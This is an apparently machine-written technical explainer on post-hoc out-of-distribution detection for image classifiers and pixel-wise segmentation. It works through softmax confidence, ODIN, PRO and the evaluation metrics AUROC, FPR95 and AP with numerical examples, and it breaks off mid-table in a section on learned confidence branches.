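# Post-hoc detection of out-of-distribution inputs in deep classifiers and in pixel-wise segmentation

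## How unfamiliar inputs are detected and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that a trained classifier has no class for. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes from its training data and assigns one of them to every input, including pictures of things that are not on the list. A detector gives each answer a score to help decide whether to rely on it.

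*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) shows a street photograph with two storage crates in it. A network that labels every pixel of a road scene marked the crates almost entirely as road. The network had no class for crates, so any label would have been wrong, but "road" is about the worst one available because a planning system that relied on it would treat the crates as free space.

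### From features to probabilities

A deep classifier passes an image through many layers. Just before the end it has reduced the image to a vector of activations, the penultimate features, written here as h. The last layer computes one number per class from that vector, zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where training has set the weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ. These raw numbers are the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits of all n classes into probabilities:

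pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax exponentiates each class score and divides each result by their sum, so the class probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Because the formula has no term for "none of these", all of the probability goes to the known classes even when an image gives little support to any of them.

If a classifier assigns logits of 6, 2 and 1 to road, car and person, softmax gives road a probability of 0.976. Subtracting 5 from each logit gives 1, −3 and −4 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it scales the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image with weak evidence for every class can get the same 0.976 for road as an image with strong evidence for road.

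The exponential in the softmax also exaggerates differences between logits. If one class's logit exceeds another's by 1, its probability is about 2.7 times as high; if by 5, about 148 times. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this as the reason classifiers seldom produce the even spread of probabilities one might hope for on unfamiliar inputs.

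Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "closed-set assumption" for the premise that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation*, conclude that failures on inputs from outside that distribution are unavoidable, since no list of visual classes comes close to covering the world, and that these failures often go unnoticed.

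### What counts as unfamiliar

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the data and classes on which the classifier was trained. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not, and in most benchmarks they show objects from classes not seen in training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and gave one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of image-level detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. These distributions are over pairs of images and labels, so a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier, whose training distribution includes no images labelled "car".

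In practice, Zhang and colleagues decide whether an input is ID by its label, so they count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID even if the training set never contained that kind of blur. Taken literally, this definition would make the photograph OOD. They call such a change covariate shift, meaning that the look of the input changes (weather, camera, artistic style) but its class is still a known one. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for road scenes, uses the same criterion. It treats an object that fits no class definition as an anomaly, but not a car in a novel colour. Chan, Lis and colleagues acknowledge that some classes have no sharp boundary, since cars shade into vans and vans into rickshaws.

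Some OOD inputs are harder than others to tell from known ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier for apes and bears. A meerkat is near-OOD, a new animal in a familiar kind of picture, while a house number is far-OOD. An ape of a breed missing from the training set is neither, because its class is known and only its sub-class is new. Jaeger and colleagues object to the word "near" because it leaves out a range of such milder changes, which are even closer to the training data and can also make the classifier fail.

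The near and far groups are sometimes based on detector performance instead of content. For a classifier of ten everyday categories, Zhang and colleagues put other everyday objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. For a classifier with a thousand classes, they found the semantic boundary too ambiguous and grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" on that benchmark therefore partly means "easy for existing detectors", so good far-OOD results may partly reflect how the datasets were grouped.

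### Leaving the classifier alone, or retraining it

A detector consists of a scoring function and a threshold. An anomaly score is meant to be high for unfamiliar inputs, so the detector flags inputs that score at or above the threshold. A confidence score is meant to be high for familiar inputs, so the detector flags inputs that score below the threshold. Negating one kind of score gives the other. The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class.

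Post-hoc detectors take a trained classifier as it is and use the logits, intermediate features or gradients it already contains (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026, *From Misclassifications to Outliers*). They usually leave the classifier's predictions unchanged, and someone who has bought a network from a supplier can often add such a detector without training anything.

Training-based methods change how the model learns, and the best known is outlier exposure. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, a survey of the segmentation literature, describe it as adding an auxiliary set of outlier images to the training data, with a loss that keeps training the model on the original task while pushing it towards low confidence on the outliers. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, point out that the possible OOD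 inputs are endless, so no collection can represent them all.

A post-hoc detector may still have been tuned on OOD data, since many have adjustable settings. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for choosing these settings on the test data, which inflates the measured performance. They set aside separate validation images whose classes do not appear in the test data.

### Calibration, wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

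A score can serve several purposes, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were worse calibrated even though they made fewer errors, and recommended temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single constant before the softmax. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the constant is fitted on held-out data and that classification accuracy does not change. Accuracy stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest. However, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a paper on object detectors in new domains, notes that temperature scaling assumes validation data from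 the same distribution and that calibration often breaks when the domain shifts.

Detection needs only a good ordering of scores. Jaeger and colleagues argue that ordering and calibration are independent. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and attaches 0.8 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every score would ruin its calibration but leave the ordering intact. An operator who wants to discard the least certain 20% of cases can choose a cut-off from validation data without interpreting the raw scores, although the share will hold only as long as later inputs resemble the validation set. The MSP cannot always be read as the probability of being right, because with n classes it never falls below 1/n. With ten classes, for example, it cannot represent a 1% chance of being right.

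Inputs can be ordered to detect classification errors or to detect examples from a different distribution, and Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguish the two tasks. If the ape-and-bear classifier calls a bear an ape, the image is ID but the answer is wrong, so an error detector should flag it and an OOD detector should not. Both detectors should flag a house number, since none of the classifier's available answers could be correct.

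According to Jaeger and colleagues, much of the OOD literature is confused on this point. Researchers typically set out to catch a classifier's failures, but then test whether a score can tell two datasets apart. That test rewards a detector for accepting ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and which inputs count as outliers is subjective under covariate shift. Jaeger and colleagues prefer to score a detector against the classifier's actual errors. Their complaint is fair where only the classifier's answer matters, but a driving system may also need to detect that an object is of an unknown kind, which an error flag does not show. Li and colleagues use separate scores and thresholds for whether the input is ID and whether the label is trustworthy. Their system accepts a prediction only if it passes both tests, and the acceptance counts as a success only if the input is ID and the label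 is right.

### A class and a score for every pixel

Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image. The network produces a vector of logits for each pixel, softmax turns the vector into probabilities, and the most probable class becomes the pixel's label. An image of 1024 by 2048 pixels involves about two million classifications, although neighbouring ones draw on overlapping parts of the image. Every label comes from the same fixed list of classes, even when the pixel shows something not on the list. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger in a street scene that a segmentation network labels "person" with high confidence.

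A pixel-level detector computes an anomaly score at every position, because flagging that whole image would be of little use when most of it is ordinary street. These scores form an anomaly map, in which the tiger should stand out from the road, cars and houses. A threshold turns the map into a mask of ID and OOD pixels.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector has scored 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. When all 25 are sorted from most to least suspicious, the OOD images rank 1st, 3rd, 4th, 8th and 15th.

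Any threshold divides this list in two. With a threshold after place 4, the detector catches three of the five OOD images and raises one false alarm. With a threshold further down the list, it catches more but also raises more false alarms. Accuracy summarizes this trade-off poorly because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, when one group is much larger than the other, a detector can score well by always guessing the larger group.

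AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD example ranks above a random ID example. In this example, the 20 ID and 5 OOD images form 100 pairs. The OOD images have 0, 1, 1, 4 and 10 ID images above them, so 16 pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 84%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC is the same whichever group is called "positive", because the label doesn't affect which pairs are in the right order.

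FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and it depends on which group is positive. Liang and colleagues count ID images as positive. The detector must then accept 19 of the 20 ID images, which puts the threshold just after place 2. It also accepts the OOD images in places 3, 4, 8 and 15, which are four of the five, so the FPR95 is 80%. If OOD images are positive instead, the detector must flag at least 95% of them, which means all five. The threshold moves down to place 15, 10 of the 20 ID images lie above it, and the FPR95 is 50%.

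The detector and the ranking are the same in both cases, but the first figure is the rate of missed unfamiliar inputs and the second is the rate of false alarms on familiar ones. Image-level papers usually follow the first convention and pixel-level papers the second. Zhao and colleagues, for example, define pixel-level FPR95 as the share of ID pixels flagged when recall on OOD pixels reaches 95%. But Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive even though they work with whole images. FPR95 values from different papers can therefore be compared only if the papers define the metric the same way.

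Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's precision as its recall rises. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly positive, and recall is the share of all positives that are flagged. With OOD as the positive class, precision in the example list is 1/1 at the first OOD image, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/8 and 5/15 at the next four. The mean of these five values is 0.65, so the AP is 65%. With ID as the positive class, the same list would have an AP of 96%.

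To see the effect of rarity, replace every ID image with ten copies that have the same score:

| Measure | 20 ID, 5 OOD | 200 ID, 5 OOD |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| FPR95, ID positive (OOD images missed) | 80% | 80% |
| FPR95, OOD positive (ID images flagged) | 50% | 50% |
| AP, OOD positive | 65% | 31% |
| AP, ID positive | 96% | over 99% |

AUROC and both versions of FPR95 don't change, because they are calculated from rates within each group. AP for the OOD images drops by half, because there are now ten times as many false alarms. A random detector's AP roughly equals the share of positives, which is 20% at first and then 2.4%, so an AP means little without that share.

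Road scenes are far more imbalanced than this. Chan and colleagues list datasets in which anomalous or obstacle pixels make up between 0.07% and 13.8% of all pixels. In one of them, anomalies cover 0.23% of the pixels and known classes cover 81%. If a detector caught 95% of the anomalous pixels in that dataset and flagged 5% of the known-class pixels, about 19 in 20 flagged pixels would be false alarms. Blum and colleagues therefore rank detectors by AP, and also report FPR95 because the number of false alarms at high recall matters for safety.

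Neither measure accounts for objects. *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023) warns that pixel-level metrics may hardly penalise a model for missing a small anomaly, however important it is. If a test set contained one obstacle of 99,000 pixels and another of 1,000, a detector could miss the second entirely and still reach a pixel-level recall of 99%.

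## Maximum softmax probability and ODIN

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the obvious first score to try because every classifier already computes it. It needs no extra pass through the network, and its only setting is the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later detectors. Salehi and colleagues credit Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Earlier work on anomalies in deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used public datasets, training on one and taking unfamiliar inputs from another.

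### What the baseline can do

For images they trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten everyday classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). For text they used a classifier of film reviews, one that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, and a tagger that labels each word of Wall Street Journal articles with its part of speech. They also tested a speech recogniser trained on spoken English. A selection of their results:

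| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| Film reviews | Reviews of other products | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
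| Wall Street Journal | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Wall Street Journal | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |
| Spoken English | Spoken Chinese | 85% | 64% |

These values are poor estimates of the probability that a prediction is correct. On Gaussian noise, the digit classifier gave its top class 91% on average, and a classifier with 100 classes still gave its top class 77%. Misclassified in-distribution images also received high values, averaging 86% for MNIST and 80% for CIFAR-10.

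The MSP is much more reliable for ranking inputs than as a probability. If most real digits score 0.99, a threshold of 0.95 would catch an input that scores 0.91, even though 0.91 is a high probability. This is how the AUROC can be 90% when noise has a mean score of 91%. The MSP also helps detect errors on familiar images, with an AUROC of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. The AUROC fell as the classifiers' error rate rose from 1.7% to 21%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured how far the whole probability vector is from uniform, and the results were close to those of the MSP.

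The weblog result is the weakest in the table. Weblog sentences resemble newswire more than tweets do, and the tagger was very confident on them. A second speech experiment shows more clearly that the MSP responds to unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that they disrupt classification. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simpler network that classifies speech one short frame at a time, then added background noise from places such as airports and restaurants. The noise barely changed the network's error rate, which was 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech. In some cases the MSP separated distorted speech from clean speech poorly, with an AUROC of 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise.

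To show that the network held more information than that, they attached a decoder that reconstructs the input and a small module trained to tell clean examples from artificially noised ones. Across nine kinds of unfamiliar audio, the module's mean AUROC was 97%, compared with 80% for the MSP. But the module is less convenient than the MSP because it needs extra training and examples of noise.

In 2021, Salehi and colleagues still called the MSP baseline nontrivial to surpass. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares it with a score that measures whether the predicted label and its confidence stay stable under six mild changes to the image, including a slight rotation, blur and added noise. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the MSP was better at finding errors on clean images (AUROC 0.920 against 0.904) and slightly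 better at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 (0.853 against 0.844). It was much worse at telling clean images from those altered by an attacker. Changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value gave the wrong class such high confidence that the MSP's AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing, while the consistency score reached 0.83.

### ODIN step by step

Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), also thresholds the top softmax probability, but it softens the softmax with a temperature and slightly changes the image before scoring it.

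Write z*(x) for the largest of the n logits. The softmax score at temperature T is

S(x; T) = exp(z*(x)/T) / (exp(z₁(x)/T) + … + exp(zₙ(x)/T)).

At T = 1 this is the MSP. A larger T shrinks all differences between logits and so evens out the probabilities. The altered image is

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

Here ∇ₓ log S is the gradient of the log score with respect to the image, a list of numbers that tell how much the log score would change if each pixel value rose a little. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The two minus signs cancel, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score. The full procedure runs as follows:

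1. Run the image x through the network and compute S(x; T) for the top class.
2. Send the gradient of log S back through the network to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score, which gives x̃.
4. Run x̃ through the network and compute its score S(x̃; T).
5. Accept the image as ID if this score lies above a threshold δ, and flag it otherwise.

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image instead of one forward pass. If the detector accepts the image, the system keeps the classifier's prediction for the original image.

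ODIN's perturbation has the opposite effect to an adversarial attack. An attack makes a change too small to see that lowers the score of the correct class until the network misclassifies the input. ODIN raises the score of the class the network already predicts, so it doesn't need the correct label. Liang and colleagues often used a step of 0.0014 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which is about a third of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

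### What the temperature does to the ranking

Changing the temperature doesn't change an image's top class, but it can change which of two images scores higher. Kalita and Singh remark that temperature scaling improves calibration without changing the ranking of the MSP, but the ranking across images can change, as a small example shows.

Take a classifier with four classes: dog, cat, car and truck. A photograph of a dog produces the logits (8, 6, 0, 0). An unfamiliar image produces (5.2, 2, 2, 2). The scores at several temperatures are:

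| T | Dog, ID | Unfamiliar image, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.623 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.315 |
| 1000 | 0.2511 | 0.2506 |

The MSP (T = 1) scores the unfamiliar image higher than the dog. At every larger temperature in the table, the dog correctly scores higher. The order changes just above T = 1.1.

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the top class's term turns the score into 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap/T)), where each gap is the distance from the top logit to one of the others. At T = 1 the dog's gap of 2 to "cat" adds 0.135 to the sum, while its two gaps of 8 add only 0.0003 each. The dog's score therefore depends almost entirely on the gap to "cat", and looking nothing like a car or a truck barely raises it. The unfamiliar image has three gaps of 3.2, which add 0.041 each and 0.122 in all, slightly less than the dog's total, so it scores slightly higher.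 At T = 10 the dog's gaps add 0.82, 0.45 and 0.45, while the unfamiliar image's add 0.73 each, so the two large gaps now give the dog the higher score.

With only two classes there is a single gap, so no temperature can reorder the images. The effect needs at least three.

Liang and colleagues explain it with an expansion for large T. When every gap is small compared with T, exp(−gap/T) is close to 1 − gap/T + gap²/(2T²). Adding these up gives

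S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (n − (n−1)·U₁/T + (n−1)·U₂/(2T²)),

where U₁ is the mean of the n − 1 gaps and U₂ is the mean of their squares. A larger U₁ raises the score and a larger U₂ lowers it. They summarise this as a score that behaves like (U₁ − U₂/2T)/T.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that familiar images tend to have a larger U₁. Familiar images also tend to have a larger U₂ than unfamiliar images with the same U₁. Since U₂ equals the square of U₁ plus the variance of the gaps, the gaps of these familiar images are more uneven. In their illustration, a dog's logit for "cat" is close to the top one, while those for "car" and "truck" are far below. An image from another dataset had one large logit and the rest about equal. In the example above, U₁ is 6 for the dog and 3.2 for the unfamiliar image, and U₂ is 44 and 10.24. The second term therefore lowers the dog's score more. Raising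 T shrinks that term faster than the first, until U₁ alone determines the ranking.

This also explains why raising the temperature further eventually stops helping. Liang and colleagues prove that the detection error without perturbation converges to a constant as T grows, and in their experiments little changed above about T = 100. The expansion is valid only at high temperatures, so it only roughly explains what goes wrong at T = 1, where the explanation based on the runner-up is exact.

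U₁ is also n/(n−1) times the difference between the top logit and the average logit. Subtracting the same amount from all logits leaves U₁ unchanged, so at any temperature the softmax score still doesn't reflect whether the evidence is weak for every class.

High temperatures are useless for calibration. At T = 1000, a four-class classifier gives every image a score close to 0.25, and the scores differ only in the third or fourth decimal place.

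### Why a small step in the image might help

For a small enough step, calculus gives the new log score as

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The sum appears because each pixel value moves in its own favourable direction, so every contribution is positive and none cancels another. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and many tiny contributions can add up.

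The same step thus raises the softmax score more for an image with a steeper gradient. Liang and colleagues found larger gradient sums in their CIFAR-10 network for CIFAR-10 images than for images from most of the out-of-distribution datasets. The difference remained among images with equal softmax scores, so the step can separate images that the original score could not.

At high temperatures, log S depends on the image almost only through U₁, so the step raises U₁, and ODIN in effect ranks images by U₁ + ε · ‖∇ₓU₁‖₁. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a U₁ of 5, but ‖∇ₓU₁‖₁ is 800 for the familiar image and 300 for the unfamiliar one. A step of 0.0014 raises U₁ to about 6.1 and 5.4, respectively. If the step is too large, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate, and Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse with large ε.

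The argument rests on a measurement, so it does not guarantee that other networks will have steeper gradients on familiar images. ODIN relies on the size of the gradient, but later work has also found a pattern in its direction. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, report that the directions that strengthen the predicted class stay fairly consistent near a familiar image and become disorganised around an unfamiliar one.

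### ODIN's original results

Liang and colleagues mainly tested two kinds of network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The OOD images came from TinyImageNet (photographs of 200 kinds of object), the scene collections LSUN and iSUN, and random noise. They reduced the TinyImageNet and LSUN images to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels in two ways, by cropping out a patch or by shrinking the whole image. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images that the detector misses.

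| Network, training data | Unfamiliar images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
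| DenseNet, 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

The first row is the result quoted in the paper's abstract, and it is among the best in the table. On the same test, the Wide ResNet still accepted nearly a quarter of the out-of-distribution images. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, shrinking the TinyImageNet images instead of cropping them raised ODIN's FPR95 from 17.3% to 44.3%. Liang and colleagues suggest that a cropped patch holds only local detail, while a shrunken image keeps the overall composition that CIFAR images also have. A statistical distance between the image sets is consistent with this explanation. It is 0.41 between CIFAR-100 and cropped TinyImageNet, and 0.088 between CIFAR-100 and the shrunken version. Part of the drop from 34.7% to 4.3% reported in the abstract is therefore due to an easy test.

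For the hard case in the last row, Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing, so the two groups of images come from the same source and differ only in their classes. ODIN lowered the FPR95 by three percentage points and raised the AUROC from 76.6% to 77.8%. An image of a red pepper, from an unseen class, produced logits much like those of an apple, from a known class, with the second and third largest close to the largest in both. Changing the temperature cannot separate images whose logits have the same pattern of gaps.

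ODIN also gives low scores to in-distribution images that are hard to classify. With the threshold set to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the rejected ones. Low scores therefore help catch classification errors, but using them for OOD detection at this threshold also rejects many in-distribution images.

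### How the settings were chosen

These results depend on tuning with OOD data. For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then tested on the rest of the dataset. The MSP results in the other column involved no such tuning. An operator cannot tune a deployed detector this way without knowing which OOD images it will receive.

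They anticipated the objection and tested whether settings tuned on one dataset worked on another. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 on cropped TinyImageNet was 4.3% for six of the seven tuning sets, two of which were pure noise, and 6.6% for the seventh, cropped LSUN. They concluded that the choice of tuning images seems unimportant.

That holds for the sets they tried, but none of those was near-OOD. For the split of CIFAR-100 into 80 and 20 classes, tuning ODIN on the DenseNet gave T = 1 and a step of 0.0002. For nearly all the other photographic sets, the same network got T = 1000 and steps at least ten times as large. The best version of ODIN on the hardest test was therefore the MSP computed on a very slightly perturbed input. Settings tuned on scenes or noise would have been quite different, and the transfer experiment doesn't show how well they would have worked on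 this split, because it used only networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The seventh tuning set is informative for another reason. In the main experiments, tuning on cropped LSUN chose T = 1000 and no perturbation at all. If the transfer experiment arrived at the same settings, its figures show what temperature does alone:

| Unfamiliar images (DenseNet, CIFAR-10) | MSP | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on cropped TinyImageNet |
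|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |

On this reading, temperature scaling accounted for most of the improvement for this network. The input perturbation step roughly halved the remaining errors on two of the sets but worsened the results on cropped LSUN.

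Later researchers have mostly used ODIN as a fixed recipe or borrowed parts of it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists it first among the post-hoc refinements of the MSP. *VMF-GOS* (2026) applies ODIN's input step before a different score, one computed from all the logits. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) runs ODIN untuned at T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014, because choosing ε on labelled OOD images would break the study's rules. Generalized ODIN changes the training to avoid needing OOD data. Angus, Czarnecki and Salay applied the original ODIN to individual pixels.

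### PRO: lowering the score instead

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned ODIN's step round. Their method, PRO (Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection), looks for the lowest confidence score in the neighbourhood of an image. For a confidence score g, such as the MSP, the new score is

g*(x) = the minimum of g(x + δ) over all changes δ that move no pixel value by more than ε.

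Nobody can search all such changes, so PRO takes a few steps downhill:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ε · sign(∇g(xₜ)).

The method scores the original image and each altered version, then returns the lowest score. Keeping the minimum matters because a step against the gradient does not always lower the score. Chen and colleagues found that large steps raised many OOD scores.

PRO is based on the idea that small changes to an image should lower a classifier's confidence less when the image is familiar. Training rewards confidence on the training images, which tends to leave the score fairly flat around similar images. Training doesn't control the score around unfamiliar images, so confidence may be high on one of them but collapse after a small change. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have an MSP of 0.95, but their lowest scores under small changes are 0.93 and 0.70. PRO separates the two images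 because it uses these lowest scores.

Chen and colleagues derive a partial guarantee for networks trained to resist attacks. Such training keeps the loss low even under the worst small change to a training image. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct class, so if its worst-case average is below L, the average worst-case probability is above exp(−L), which is about 0.82 for L = 0.2. This gives a lower bound on the average score of familiar images, but it doesn't show that the scores of OOD images fall further. For that, they rely on measurements, in which the scores of OOD images did shift more.

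PRO's premise seems to conflict with ODIN's. A very small step that lowers the log score changes it by as much as one that raises it. If familiar images have steeper gradients at equal scores, a small downward step should lower their scores more and make detection worse. Some of the conflict comes from different measurements. Chen and colleagues averaged the change in the score over each group, whereas Liang and colleagues also compared images with equal scores, and several steps can go beyond the range where the linear approximation holds. But the networks probably differ as well. On CIFAR-10, one version of PRO used a temperature of 1000 and five steps of 0.001 in its example settings, close to ODIN's usual values but in the opposite direction. Its mean AUROC over six OOD sets was 91.5%, against 89.8% for the MSP and 86.3% for ODIN, so ODIN's direction seems wrong for the benchmark's networks.

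Chen and colleagues attribute ODIN's poor performance to its input perturbation, which they say adds false confidence to near-OOD images but leaves the already high confidence of in-distribution images unchanged. This is plausible at T = 1, where a score of 0.999 can barely rise. It cannot be the whole explanation at T = 1000, because with ten classes every score is near 0.1 and has room to rise.

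Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, without choosing a direction, and measure the median and spread of the resulting scores. On CIFAR-10, the spread alone, a measure of the score's instability, gave a mean AUROC of 70.5%, against 83.7% for the median. Instability therefore helps detect out-of-distribution inputs, but less than the median score does. They also argue that ODIN and PRO each withstand an attacker who pushes the score in one direction but are vulnerable to one who pushes it in the other.

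Kalita and Singh's results are less encouraging for detecting errors. Among clean images with a similar gap between the top two logits, how far mild changes to the image moved the logits barely separated right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.515). For detecting photographs of house numbers as OOD, the full consistency score did worse than the MSP (0.841 against 0.890), but a version that used only added noise did better (0.910).

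Chen and colleagues ran PRO on OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, both on the MSP and on GEN, a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities. These are the AUROCs for ordinary networks, averaged over the datasets in each group:

| Training data and test | MSP | PRO on MSP | GEN | PRO on GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.0% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.7% | 90.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
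| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 80.3% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.8% | 78.3% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 76.0% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 85.2% | 85.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

PRO's gains are clearest on CIFAR-10, where applying it to the MSP cut the mean FPR95 for near-OOD images from 48% to 35%. On the near-OOD sets, PRO on GEN roughly tied with the best competitor, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space. Over all six sets, it fell slightly behind that detector. With a network trained to be robust, PRO on GEN reached a mean AUROC of 95.0% over the six sets, compared with 92.1% for GEN alone and 93.3% for the distance detector.

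PRO takes up to seven steps, each requiring a backward pass. Chen and colleagues chose the step size and the number of steps on the benchmark's validation data. Their choices ranged from one step of 0.00001 for one version of PRO on ImageNet to seven steps of 0.0005 for another on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the gains mostly shrink to a point or less, and PRO slightly lowers GEN's AUROC on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the scores of familiar images respond. When they applied the same change of 0.001 to networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, these scores barely moved with 10 classes and moved more as the number of classes grew. With 1,000 classes, a downward step also lowers the confidence of many familiar images considerably, which narrows the difference that PRO depends on.

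## Trained confidence outputs and the Mahalanobis distance

MSP, ODIN and PRO all use softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Developers can use training data in two ways to get a score without this limitation. They can add a confidence output to the network and train it together with the classes, or they can leave a finished network unchanged, record where the training images fall in its feature space, and measure how far a new input lies from them. Only the distance approach is post-hoc, but it still requires the training images or statistics computed from them, and someone who has bought a finished network may have neither.

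### The confidence branch

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, add a small branch that takes the same penultimate features as the class layer and outputs one number c between 0 and 1. No dataset has labels for how confident a classifier should be, so they train c indirectly. They compare this to an exam in which a student can ask for hints but loses a few marks for each one, so the number of hints shows how unsure the student was.

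Let p be the network's class probabilities for a training image, and y the true label, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A hint replaces p with a mixture of the two:

p′ = c · p + (1 − c) · y

The loss is

L = −log p′(correct class) − λ · log c,

where λ sets the price of hints. At c = 1 the prediction stays as it was, the penalty is zero, and training proceeds as usual. As c approaches 0, the true label replaces the prediction and the first term vanishes, but the penalty grows without limit.

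With λ = 0.5, the loss for a well-classified image and a badly classified one works out as follows:

| Probability of the correct class | c | Probability after the hint | −log p′ | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
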